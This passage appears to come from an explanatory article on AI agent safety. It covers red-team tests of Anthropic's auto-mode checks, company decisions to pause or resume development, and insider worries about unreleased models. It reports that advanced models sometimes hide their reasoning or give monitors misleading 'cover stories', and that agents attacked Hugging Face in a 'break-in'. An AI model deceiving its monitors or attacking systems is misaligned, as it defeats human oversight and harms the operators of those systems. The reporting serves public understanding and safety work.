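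Such checks can improve. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past auto mode and kept another set secret. The strengthened check caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those that the earlier version had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. The secret set is the more persuasive part of the test because Anthropic could not adjust its product to those attacks.

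The attacks were artificial and deliberately difficult, so the 7 percent miss rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. Anthropic says that auto mode "does not eliminate risk". A better check can also encourage people to leave agents running longer and with more access, which could offset some of the safety it adds.

Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security company NyxLab, expects more incidents and told Fortune that the task is increasingly to decide what authority agents have and "which actions require approval". This is more modest than what Newport or Krueger propose, and it would not satisfy anyone who thinks future models will be able to get past such checks by deception.

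### Whether companies will continue

The claim that companies will keep running loops unsupervised is a prediction about their decisions, and recent decisions give evidence for and against it. After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some tests to add monitoring and other safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because of potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic said its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

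Neither company stopped for long. Anthropic made auto mode the default the same month and extended it to most Claude apps in the autumn. OpenAI has been training the more capable model behind the Navier–Stokes proof since 28 August, nine days after the Axios report. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, quoted by Fortune (2026), said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. That explains why one company might not stop alone, but rules that applied to all of them would change those incentives.

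By November, the disagreement had spread to what Anthropic and OpenAI should do with their unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. According to them, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

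Reinforcement learning can reward cheating. Another concern in the sources is that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, automated review based on a model's written reasoning will become less reliable as the need for it grows. Checks on what an action would change should remain more reliable, because they do not depend on the model's explanation.

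The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small minority at companies with thousands of staff. Worried employees may also be more willing to speak to a reporter. But public statements by senior people support at least part of the account. Mills quotes Anthropic's alignment lead as writing in September that development is "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The Anthropic spokesperson also denied that keeping a model internal makes it safe. The July break-in supports that view, because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI never intended to release.
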